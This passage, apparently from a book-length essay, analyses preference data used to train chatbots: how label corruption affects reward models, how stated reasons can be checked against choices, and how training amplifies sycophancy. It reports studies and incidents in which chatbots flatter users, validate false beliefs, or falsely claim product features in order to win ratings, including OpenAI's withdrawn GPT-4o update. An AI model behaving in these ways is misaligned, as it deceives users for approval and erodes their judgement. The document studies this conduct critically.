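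Halving sounds drastic, yet it is roughly what the Bradley-Terry formula predicts for a model that learns the corrupted data perfectly. Suppose that a share p of people prefer answer A and that a share s of all labels are reversed at random. The share of labels in favour of A is then

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s

If A's true share of preferences is 0.8 and 20% of labels are reversed at random, A's recorded share is (0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.68. The gap between the two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of A's share divided by B's. It falls from ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 to ln(0.68/0.32) = 0.75, so reversing 20% of the labels removes almost half of the gap. A still scores higher, because random errors shrink the gap without reversing it as long as they affect fewer than half of the labels.

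This is also why pairwise accuracy, the usual check on a reward model, barely changed. It is the share of test pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the answer people chose, so it depends only on the order of the scores. It fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed, by 2.5 with 20% and by 4.5 with 30%. It collapsed only at 50%, where the labels are no better than coin tosses.

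Wu treats this as a blind spot, and a company that looked only at accuracy could miss a good deal of corruption. At 10% corruption, the model ranked 11.3% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on clean labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Two models trained on the same clean labels from different random starting points would also rank some pairs differently, and many of the pairs that changed presumably had close scores anyway.

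Other checks did better. A standard test that counts the pairs on which two models disagree identified the corrupted model in 64% of comparisons when 10% of labels were corrupted, and in all comparisons when 20% or more were. But the test requires a comparison model trained on clean labels, which a company that suspects its labels doesn't have.

The original dataset's labels are noisy too. Its annotators agreed with Anthropic's researchers on about 63% of pairs, and Wu infers from this that 10% to 15% of the labels were already wrong. That estimate looks low, because if annotators and researchers made mistakes independently and equally often, each would have to be wrong about 25% of the time to agree on only 63% of pairs. But some of the disagreement must come from people who really do prefer different answers, and it isn't clear that those labels are wrong.

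Wu then tested whether the damage carries over to the answers a user would see. The test used best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of several answers. With clean labels, selection improved the answers by 0.335 on Wu's scale. With 50% of labels reversed, it improved them by almost nothing, although the corrupted model's scores for the answers it selected kept rising as it had more to choose from.

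The first of these results is what we should expect from a model trained on coin tosses. The second is true of any scorer, since the highest of ten numbers is on average higher than the highest of five, whatever the numbers mean. The second result is still a useful warning that a rising reward score doesn't show that answers are getting better. A reward model trained on the uncorrupted labels, not a group of people, rated the quality of the answers, so the experiment measures how far the corrupted model departs from the original picks. If those picks favoured answers that merely seemed accurate, as the car buyer's did, the clean model would have learned the same preference.

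Random errors also tied the model's scores more closely to answer length. Even the clean model tended to give longer answers higher scores, with a correlation of 0.16. According to the paper's appendix, this rose to 0.22 with 10% and 20% of the labels reversed, and to 0.29 with 30%. These correlations are weak, and even the strongest accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. At 50% the correlation dropped back to 0.15 because all the scores had bunched together near zero, but the rank correlation with length was at its highest. Wu's explanation is that a model with nothing to learn from the labels falls back on length instead of giving arbitrary scores. The arithmetic above treats errors as a simple loss of strength, so it slightly understates the harm done by random errors.

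### When the errors all point the same way

Real mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly over all pairs. People miss swaps more often when they hardly preferred either option, and they probably misclick at least as often on those pairs as on others. Wu therefore also reversed the labels on selected pairs, either the 30% that a clean model separated most clearly or the 30% it separated least clearly. Reversing the second group did more damage, and people are most likely to make mistakes on such close pairs. But Wu reversed every label in the group, whereas people with barely any preference would pick the wrong option about half the time, and their errors would mostly cancel out.

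Errors that all favour the same kind of answer don't cancel out. Suppose the car buyer had told the chatbot she was fairly sure the belt was due, and that one answer corrects her while the other agrees. Suppose too that 60% of people in her position actually prefer the corrective answer, but 40% of those people endorse the agreeable one because it is pleasanter to read or because they don't like being told they are wrong. The corrective answer then gets 0.6 × 0.6, or 36% of the picks, and the agreeable one gets 64%. The log-odds for the corrective answer fall from 0.41 to −0.58. A reward model that fit these picks accurately would score agreement higher.

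In this example, 24% of all labels are wrong. If the same number of errors had fallen at random, the corrective answer would still have won with about 55%. The number of wrong labels matters less than whether the errors favor one side, which a company can't learn from the error rate alone.

The order of endorsements can reverse even if only a minority of users endorse the answer they don't prefer. If a share p of users prefer the corrective answer and a share r of those users endorse the other one, the order reverses once p(1 − r) drops below one half. For p = 0.6, this happens when more than one in six of them endorse the other answer. For p = 0.8, it happens when more than three in eight do.

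If random errors have pulled 80% down to 68%, a company can still identify the preferred answer with the same certainty by collecting about three times as many labels. With the one-sided errors, extra labels only make the company more certain of the wrong result.

Swap tests imitate mistakes in which the record shows something other than what the person picked. These errors are mostly random, because display faults and slips of the mouse don't systematically benefit flattering answers. But in the example, everyone who endorsed the agreeable answer meant to, so recording choices more carefully would not bring the share back to 60%.

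## How to check stated reasons against what drives the choice

When someone deliberately picks an agreeable answer and writes that it was more accurate, the system records her pick correctly, and only her reason is in doubt. Researchers can test such reasons by fitting a statistical model to many picks, removing the feature users named, repeating the question later, making users give something up for their choice, asking again once the outcome is known, or including an occasional swap trial. All six methods can mislead, and a company that relies on just one may mistake an unstable preference for a false reason.

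### Fitting weights to the picks

For the first check, a researcher measures several features of both answers in each pair, such as length, formatting, correctness and agreement with the user. She then works out how much each feature must have counted to produce the picks. The usual tool is a logit model, which is the Bradley-Terry formula with each answer's score split into a weighted sum of its features:

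ln(P(A over B) / P(B over A)) = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + …

Here a₁ and b₁ are the values of the first feature in answers A and B, and w₁ is that feature's weight. A weight of zero means that the feature made no difference to the picks after the model adjusted for the other features.

Suppose 400 users each compare a correct answer with an incorrect one, and 90% of them write that they chose the more accurate answer. In 200 of the pairs the correct answer is also the longer one, and 160 people (80%) pick it. In the other 200 it is the shorter one, and only 60 people (30%) pick it. If c is the weight of being correct and l the weight of being longer, then

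c + l = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39

c − l = ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85

Solving these gives c = 0.27 and l = 1.12, so length influenced users' picks about four times as much as correctness, even though nine in ten users cited accuracy. A correct answer would win only 57% of the time against an incorrect one of the same length, while a longer answer would win 75% of the time against a shorter one that was equally correct.

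The example works because the correct answer is longer in exactly half of the pairs. If it had been longer in 360 of the 400 pairs, then 300 people (75%) would have picked the correct answer, and the picks would have seemed to confirm the comments. A regression can separate two features only if the data include enough pairs in which the features favour different answers.

The best-known application is style control on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The standard ranking gives each model a single strength score. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added weights for length and for the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. They divided the difference in length between two answers by their combined length, so 500 tokens (pieces of words) against 520 counts as nearly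 equal, but 20 against 40 doesn't.

In the results published in August 2024, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose, and tied for first place on difficult questions. Length was the dominant style feature, and formatting mattered much less. Arena, the organisation behind the site, later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone.

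Style control shows which features of an answer votes track, but the voters gave no reasons, so it can't show that anyone misreported one. Li and colleagues also warn that longer answers may be better in ways they didn't measure. Working through a reasoning problem step by step makes an answer longer and may also make it right. Controlling for length would then also remove some of the effect of quality.

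### Stated priorities and actual ratings

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares people's ratings of chatbot answers with what they had said they wanted. It uses PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people first rated how important seven qualities were to them, including factuality, safety and helpfulness. Each person then held about six conversations. At the start of each one, up to four models answered the same message, and the person scored every answer from 1 to 100.

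Length, which the survey had not asked about, had the most weight. With the other features held equal, an answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher. Relevance to the question added 3.7 points. People had rated the importance of safety at 80 out of 100 on average, yet phrases expressing caution made no detectable difference to the scores they gave. Those who considered a quality especially important gave hardly any extra weight to the text feature meant to represent it.

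Most of the text features were poor measures of the qualities, so these results are weak evidence that people don't know what they want. The number of cautious phrases was unrelated to how safe people thought an answer was, and the researchers measured factuality by counting numbers and capitalised words. They therefore tried using other participants' ratings of each model on the quality in question. People who prioritised a quality did favour models that others rated highly on it. The extra weight averaged 0.85 points, compared with zero for the text features in the same analysis.

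Longer answers also struck people as more factual and informative, which suggests a more charitable reading of a comment like the car buyer's. The answer's length may have made it seem accurate to her, and she may have picked it for that reason. She would then be reporting her impression truthfully but leaving out what caused it. Since nobody checked whether the answers in PRISM were correct, we can't tell from the study how much actual accuracy affected people's choices.

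Some comments were better guides to users' choices than others. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, while those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. Their rankings of the seven qualities did not predict how much weight they gave length. A company can probably rely more on "too long" than on "more accurate", because length is visible on the page.

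Fitted weights are much less useful for checking one person's reasons. When Chen and colleagues split each participant's conversations into random halves, the weights from one half barely predicted those from the other, with a correlation of about 0.02. Their simulations showed that six conversations are too few to do much better, even if people's weights are stable. The reasons people gave were far more consistent, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.76. But this consistency is little evidence that the reasons were true, because someone who relies on the same theory of good answers every time will also give consistent reasons.

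### Editing out the feature the user named

If several users say they picked Answer A because it gave a price, a researcher can test this by showing the original pair of answers to one random group and the same pair without the price to another. If A wins 70% of the time with the price and 69% without it, the price can't have decided many of the picks. She can also edit features that nobody mentioned, for example by cutting padding from the longer answer while keeping every fact. Unlike a regression, these experiments test whether a feature causes people to choose an answer.

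Nisbett and Wilson ran a version of this check when they removed the messy crib from the novel passage. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji instead added flaws, asking crowdworkers, experts and language models to compare machine-written answers containing deliberate mistakes. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors.

It is hard to edit only one feature of an answer. Deleting the price also makes A shorter and perhaps less confident, so the researcher should replace it with neutral text of the same length. A feature can also matter without being necessary to the choice. Someone who liked both the price and the firm "yes" might still pick A with only one of them, so a researcher who deleted the price could wrongly conclude that she hadn't cared about it.

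Accuracy is the most awkward feature to edit. If the researcher makes a correct answer wrong and people pick it just as often, they may not care about accuracy, or they may not be able to spot the error. To find out which, the researcher can tell another group which answer is wrong. If most of that group pick the other answer instead, people do want accuracy and only failed to recognise it.

### Asking the same question again

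The next check is to show people the same pair of answers a few days later, with the positions reversed and no reminder of what they picked. Someone who always picks the answer on the left will then choose a different answer the second time, whereas she would have looked consistent if the positions had stayed the same.

The share of repeated picks that agree can be turned into an error rate. Suppose that a person prefers one of the two answers and that each judgement goes wrong with probability e, independently of the other. Her two picks agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

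agreement = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

If 80% of picks agree, then 1 − 2e(1 − e) = 0.8, where e is the error rate of each judgement, so e = (1 − √0.6)/2, or about 11%. This is lower than the 20% disagreement rate because an error in either judgement alone makes the two disagree.

A small test on chatbot answers found lower agreement. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time, which the formula converts to an error rate of 20%. Where they had first called an answer only "slightly better", they agreed with themselves in 17 of 29 cases (59%), an error rate of 29%. With so few cases, random choice could plausibly explain that result. The scale also allowed "about the same", so some of the changes may have been switches to a tie. The researchers used only the stronger preferences to test their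 models.

People are also inconsistent about more serious choices. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Each person completed three to five sessions, and six pairs appeared twice in every session with the patients' positions shuffled. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were least consistent when each patient had several points in their favour. The researchers also fitted a logit model to each person's other choices, and found that people changed their answers more often when their model gave the two patients similar scores.

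The formula assumes that every judgement is equally error-prone, but 80% agreement could also arise if people always repeated their pick on 60% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest. They would then have no preference on 40% of the pairs, so inconsistent picks there would not be errors. The formula also misses lasting bias. Someone who always mistakes length for accuracy will pick the same answer every time, and her estimated error rate will be zero. People who remember their first pick will also look more consistent than they are.

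A changed pick isn't always an error, since the user may have learned something that gives them good reason to choose differently. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on, while others seemed to vary at random.

The wording and display should stay the same in both sessions, because they can change what people pick. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), participants compared short stretches of routes for a delivery vehicle on a grid. People can judge such a stretch by the points it collects or by how good the driver's decisions were. The researchers taught everyone the same scoring system, then showed some participants a number for one of the two standards and others neither number, with about 40 people in each group. Participants' choices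 shifted towards whichever standard was on the screen, although nobody had told them to use it.

Changing only the question had a smaller effect. People asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" gave slightly more weight to the points collected than people asked which path they preferred. Asking about "better decision-making" made no clear difference. Each group had only nine people, and routes on a grid are very different from paragraphs of advice. Still, a company that changes "Which answer is better?" to "Which answer is more helpful?" shouldn't assume that every change in users' picks reflects a change in what they want.

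A company also cannot estimate how unstable preferences are from disagreements between people. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair of answers. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers read samples of these pairs and listed the likely causes of disagreement, often several for one pair. They listed the amount of detail for 38% of the sampled pairs from the first dataset and 44% from the second, and errors in the answers for 14% and 24%.

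If that is right, many annotators who disagree are expressing different tastes, and each might pick the same answer again next week. An average weight for length could then hide the fact that some people want longer answers and others want shorter ones. But Zhang and colleagues identified the causes by reading the answers, as an outside observer might guess why shoppers chose a pair of stockings. Editing the length of the answers to see whether people's choices change would be a stronger test.

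### Telling a false reason from an unstable preference

Repeating a comparison and editing the feature people cited can together distinguish a false reason from an unstable preference. Suppose 200 people pick one of two answers and say they chose it for its list of steps. A week later, half of them see the same two answers with the positions reversed. The other half see the same reversal, but with the steps rewritten as a paragraph.

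If 10 of the 100 people in the first group change their pick and 11 of the 100 in the second do, their preferences are fairly stable and the list made almost no difference. The reason they gave was probably false, unless something else in the answer was enough to make them choose it anyway. If 10 change in the first group and 45 in the second, the list mattered to many of them. If about half of each group change, people had no stable preference, so there is little for a reason to explain.

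Either check alone can mislead. A researcher who ran only the edit and saw 45 people change their picks might attribute all 45 changes to the list, though some people would have changed anyway. If she ran only the repeat, she could learn that people stand by their picks, but not why. The comparison works better for groups than for individuals, because one person's changed pick could easily be due to chance.

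### Attaching a cost or a consequence

Users give up nothing when they rate an answer, so a rating is weak evidence of how strongly they prefer it. A researcher can make users give up part of their payment or wait longer to receive the answer they picked. Someone who calls an answer much better but won't wait ten seconds for it probably has a weak preference.

To test whether accuracy drives users' choices, the researcher can offer half of them a bonus if the answer they pick is correct, then estimate how much weight each group gives to correctness. If users were already choosing by accuracy as best they could, the bonus should change little. If correctness gets more weight in the bonus group, users could judge accuracy better than their picks without a bonus suggested, and "it was more accurate" overstated how hard they had tried to pick the accurate answer.

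A bonus won't help people who can't tell which answer is correct, and it might push them towards whichever answer sounds more confident. Small stakes may also make no detectable difference, as with the raffle tickets at Tübingen.

Giving a choice consequences can also change what people use it to express. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which annotators adjusted their judgements when they believed that a system would learn from them. Some overrode their own view to teach it the norms they wanted it to have. A user who knows that her click will train a chatbot may reasonably use it to show how the chatbot should treat everyone, rather than what she wanted for herself.

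### Asking again after the outcome

A company can check whether users stand by their picks by asking them again once they know how things turned out. The car buyer could rate the answer when she reads it and again after the mechanic looks at the engine.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of check with 200 people in a simulated shop. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about three products only by asking a chatbot. After deciding whether to buy, participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

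The researchers had trained two versions of the chatbot, using a larger language model to play the customer. One version learned from verdicts that the simulated customer gave straight after the conversation. The other learned from verdicts given after the customer had seen a simulated outcome, a method the researchers call hindsight simulation. The outcome didn't depend on what the chatbot had claimed about the product, so the chatbot gained nothing by raising false hopes.

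| | Trained on immediate verdicts | Trained on hindsight verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, from returned products | 64% | 23% |

A company looking only at the immediate ratings would have concluded that the two chatbots were equally good. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that products had 8K resolution, while the other correctly said that none did. People's immediate ratings of the first chatbot had no significant relationship with how well their purchase had served them.

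This is strong evidence that a rating given on the spot can miss a large difference in quality. But the researchers chose a situation that made this likely, because customers couldn't inspect the products and the outcome depended on a single fact. They also assigned the requirements and used pretend purchases. Since a language model supplied the verdicts for training, the experiment doesn't show that human feedback would have produced the same false claims.

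Ratings given after the outcome is known can also be distorted. If a chatbot advises the car buyer not to pay for an extended warranty and the gearbox fails a month later, she may well lower her rating, although the advice could have been right given the odds. She also never learns how the other answer would have worked out. In Liang's experiment, people who bought nothing received no new information, so their second rating couldn't show that they had missed a suitable product. For much of what people ask chatbots, the outcome comes years later or never. A company that hears only from users who come back will also miss those who gave up.

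### Inserting occasional swap trials

A company that employs annotators could also run occasional swap trials and ask for reasons. These would test the feedback form as well as the annotators, by showing how often a wrong record would go uncorrected and how many comments fit whichever answer is on the screen. If most comments do, the company has little reason to use them as explanations of the annotators' choices.

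Swaps should be rare so that annotators don't start looking for them. The company should restore the annotator's original choice afterwards and leave that pair out of later tests, since accepting a swap may change what people prefer. Annotators should also agree beforehand to work that may include deception, and be told about the deception at the end. Swapping answers for ordinary users would be hard to justify, because they may be about to act on them.

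A missed swap is ambiguous, as the dispute over covert detection showed. A few swaps also aren't enough to identify careless annotators, because someone who catches half of all swaps will still miss three in a row one time in eight.

### Whether behaviour is the true standard

An economist might object that these checks take comments and ratings too seriously. On this view, people show what they want by what they do, so a company should count clicks, copied answers and return visits and ignore the reasons people give.

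*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) found that people conveyed their risk preferences to an AI better through their choices than by describing what they wanted. As few as two choices could be as useful as a description. The advantage was much less clear for chatbot answers. Chen and colleagues tested six ways of predicting which answers people would pick, using either their earlier behaviour or what they had said. Behaviour was clearly better in only one, and even then mainly because adding the stated priorities had made predictions worse.

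Predicting what someone will do is also different from finding out what she wants. The cafeteria participants reliably took the third card because it was within easy reach. An office worker may return to a chatbot every day because her employer pays for it, or because it holds her old conversations. A student may copy an answer to check it elsewhere, or to show a friend how bad it is. Users who were delighted with the chatbot would produce the same clicks and visits.

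Misinformation is the most serious problem for the objection. The shoppers in Liang's experiment bought the product, which is the kind of behaviour that is supposed to reveal a preference, but most of those who had talked to the chatbot trained on immediate ratings regretted the purchase. They wanted an 8K television, and buying the product showed only that they believed they were getting one.

Behaviour therefore needs the same checks as comments. A company can move the copy button and see whether people copy answers as often, correct a false claim and see whether people still buy, or ask buyers a month later whether the purchase was a good idea.

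## Sycophancy: when users endorse the answer that agrees with them

Suppose the car buyer's engine has a timing chain rather than a belt, but she writes that she is fairly sure the timing belt is due. The chatbot replies that she is right and clearly knows her car, and she clicks the thumbs-up.

When a user endorses a chatbot's answer that agrees with her about a timing belt, her click could mean several things. She may have wanted agreement for its own sake, though that would be much more plausible if she had asked about a quarrel with her sister. She may have mistaken agreement for quality, since an answer that matches what we already think tends to look correct. Or she may have recognised and enjoyed the flattery, but on reflection would have preferred to be told to check the manual.

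The click looks the same in each case, and a company couldn't tell which it was by collecting more clicks from people like her. It might find out by giving her new information. If she wanted agreement, she should still like the answer after learning that it flattered her. If she mistook agreement for quality, she should like it less once she hears about the chain. If she would reject flattery on reflection, time to think may be enough to change her mind.

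Researchers have known for some years that people favour answers that agree with the user, and they usually cite *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by a team led by Mrinank Sharma. According to the summary in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. This finding is a fitted weight in a statistical model, so it shows that people favour agreement but not why they do.

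### Three experiments on quarrels

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how agreement affects ratings and the people who give them. They ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged that the writer behaved badly, but GPT-4o had answered that they hadn't. Each participant read either an approving reply or a critical one, then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. One experiment also varied the tone of the reply, and the other varied whether participants believed that a human or an AI had written it.

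In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat each participant's actions as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified.

The table gives the estimated effect of getting approval instead of criticism. Trust was measured from 0 to 7 and everything else from 1 to 7.

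| | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

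People gave higher ratings to the replies that left them less willing to apologise. In their messages to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approval. The effects were smaller for real conflicts than for imagined ones, perhaps because people already had settled views of their own quarrels. The researchers measured willingness to make amends, so we don't know how many people later made them.

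Some evidence suggests that participants mistook agreement for quality. They often described the approving AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), participants described the approving AI in these terms about as often as the critical one. People who thought the adviser more objective were also more influenced by its approval.

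But the experiments compared sycophancy with criticism rather than with honest advice. In the live chats, the researchers instructed the critical model to find fault whatever the person had done. They had asked participants for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants had presumably behaved well and had good reason to give a low rating to an AI that called their behaviour unacceptable. The imagined disputes largely avoid this problem because the forum had already judged the writer to be in the wrong, although a forum's verdict reflects social norms rather than fact. None of the experiments included a neutral reply because, Cheng and colleagues explain, readers tended to take neutral replies as approval.

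### How much agreement people want

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with an objective version, a mildly sycophantic one and a strongly sycophantic one. On five-point scales, participants gave the ordinary chatbot an average of 4.41 for satisfaction and 4.26 for trust, compared with 3.76 and 3.73 for the objective version. Ratings of the ordinary chatbot did not differ significantly from those of either sycophantic version.

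Extra flattery did not detectably raise ratings, while objectivity lowered them by about half a point. An ordinary chatbot may already be as agreeable as most people want. The objective version was also rated lower on respect, so people may have objected to its manner more than to its honesty. Conversations with the objective version were about as long as the others, so usage data would not have shown people's dissatisfaction.

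In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the third expected from random choice. The order in which people tried the three made no detectable difference.

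People who picked the sycophantic AI were more likely than others to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging AI more often called its advice objective. Many people therefore seem to have wanted to feel understood and to have known that this was different from getting good advice. Stated reasons can be unreliable, but usefulness would have been an equally respectable reason to give, and people who had confused agreement with quality might have been expected to give it.

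The two groups of participants were doing different things. Someone choosing a conversation partner may reasonably care most about feeling understood. But if a user asks whether she wronged her sister and mistakes the chatbot's approval for an impartial judgment, she hasn't received the judgment she asked for.

### Whether people recognise sycophancy

People can recognise sycophancy when a researcher asks them to look for it. In a study from *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations higher on sycophancy than less sycophantic ones, a very large difference for psychology research. They noticed uncritical agreement in conversations about both moral and personal matters, though the difference in ratings was larger for moral ones.

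That seems to conflict with the finding that people call an approving AI objective, but the tasks differ. Asking people about flattery draws their attention to it, just as warning them about swaps makes them catch more. Users with a thumbs-up button get no such prompt. It is also easier to see the contrast between a very sycophantic chatbot and a restrained one than to see the moderate sycophancy of an ordinary product.

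Some users notice that a chatbot is being sycophantic and like it anyway. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined users' discussions of ChatGPT and found serious concern about sycophancy in 9.46% and positive feelings about it or related behaviour in 9.96%. One user regretted having been "foolish" enough to trust ChatGPT. Others valued the validation as a form of support, and some compared it to established principles of psychotherapy. People who join such discussions aren't a representative sample, so these percentages are weak evidence about users in general.

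As of October 2026, no one seems to have published an experiment in which people rate an answer, learn that it was sycophantic and then rate it again. At the end of their live chats, Cheng and colleagues told participants whether the AI had been set to agree or disagree, but their paper includes no ratings made afterward.

The closest evidence comes from the experiment that varied the supposed author. People who thought an AI had written the reply trusted it less and rated it lower than people who thought a human had, but the reply's approval changed their view of the quarrel just as much. If a warning about sycophancy works the same way, it could lower ratings without protecting anyone's judgement.

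A simulation suggests something similar. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models users who update their beliefs perfectly from the evidence they receive. Some of these users assume that the chatbot picks its facts impartially. Others know that it may favour facts that validate them, estimate how often it does so and discount what they read accordingly. The informed users became trapped in a false belief much less often, but some still did. The simulation does not cover ratings, and real people do not reason perfectly and are unlikely to keep a running estimate of a chatbot's bias.

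### The update OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI acted on favourable ratings and released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made its chatbot more sycophantic. Among other changes, the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also believed that the clicks probably added to the sycophancy, because user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

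Before the release, the usual evaluations looked good. In an A/B test, which compares the responses of users given the new version with everyone else's, the small group who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy. It chose to rely on the users' approval over the testers' impressions.

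The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem. OpenAI lists thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns as the evidence it takes from such tests, so thumbs ratings were used both to train the model and to test it. If users tend to reward agreement, a model trained to earn thumbs-ups would become more agreeable and then do well on a test that counts them.

The episode is limited evidence about thumbs data. The company had changed several things at once, published no figures and called its explanation an early assessment, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed. It also found thumbs data useful in general, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

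It also isn't clear that users changed their minds. OpenAI withdrew the update after two days of monitoring that included user feedback, so the feedback was apparently favorable before the release and unfavorable afterwards. It may have come from different people. The update also reached far more users, some of whom published their objections, which showed others what to look for. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI gave another explanation, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. Users may enjoy praise at first but tire of it after many messages. All three explanations are plausible, and the published accounts don't show which is right.

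When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and within days the company restored the older model for paying subscribers. Campaigning for a model and paying to keep it is evidence of a more stable preference than a click is. But these users were a self-selected minority, and they had lost a familiar companion or working tool with many qualities besides agreeableness. The model they wanted back was also not the April version. Their protests show that some users have a lasting attachment to a chatbot and will pay to keep it, but not that they were attached to its sycophancy or would still want it after seeing where it had misled them.

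### Ratings in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same tension in records of ordinary use. The researchers, some of them from Anthropic, used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, without anyone seeing the users' words. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, the potential for a conversation to leave people with false beliefs, lead them to hand over moral judgements to the AI, or have it make personal decisions for them. Even the most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Sycophantic validation was the main way such beliefs could arise.

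To see how users felt about these exchanges, the researchers examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-ups than the average conversation.

When there were signs that harm had actually occurred, the share of thumbs-ups was still above average where users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average where they had acted on the AI's judgement or sent words it had written for them. In about 50 cases, people sent messages that the AI had drafted or coached them through, often to partners or relatives. Many regretted it at once, and some wrote, "It wasn't me." In about 50 other cases, people had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories or similar falsehoods, and most expressed no regret.

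The difference makes sense because a person who sends a bad message to an ex-partner may get an angry reply within minutes, while a person who comes to believe that the police are watching her may never learn that she is wrong. Until she does, she has reason to be grateful to the chatbot for confirming her belief. A high rating from her is therefore no evidence that she would approve of the conversation on reflection.

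The low ratings for regretted messages partly result from the study's method. The software often identified harm from expressions of regret, and people who express regret naturally give fewer thumbs-ups. The study could also detect regret only within the same conversation, so it missed users whose regret came later. And since nobody rated alternative answers to the same messages, we can't tell from the data whether users liked these conversations because of the risky behaviour. They may have liked long, personal conversations and rated those highly whatever the AI did. Sharma and colleagues argue only that the ratings should have been lower if people had found the behaviour obvious and unpleasant.

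### How training strengthens a slight preference

If the people who supply labels slightly prefer answers that agree with them, the trained chatbot can develop a strong tendency to agree with users. Shapira and colleagues work out when this happens.

They consider questions in which the user has signalled a false belief, so that every answer either agrees with it or corrects it. Before training, the chatbot agrees with some probability p. Training then makes answers with high reward scores more common. In the idealised version, it multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is how hard training pushes towards high scores, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The probability of agreeing changes by

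p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z

Here m₁ is the average of exp(βr) among agreeing answers, m₀ is its average among correcting answers, and Z is its average among all answers. Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

The earlier example of one-sided errors shows how large the effect can be. In it, most users actually preferred the corrective answer, but their picks gave the agreeable one an advantage of about 0.58 in the reward score. Suppose every agreeing answer has this advantage and the chatbot agrees with the false belief 30% of the time before training. With β = 1, it will agree 43% of the time after training. With β = 2 it will agree 58% of the time, and with β = 4 it will agree 81% of the time, so most users would get the answer that most of them don't prefer.

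The same process improves accuracy when people reward corrections. If corrective answers had the 0.58 advantage, β = 4 would reduce agreement from 30% to about 4%. The process also has little effect if the chatbot already almost never agrees with false beliefs, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero.

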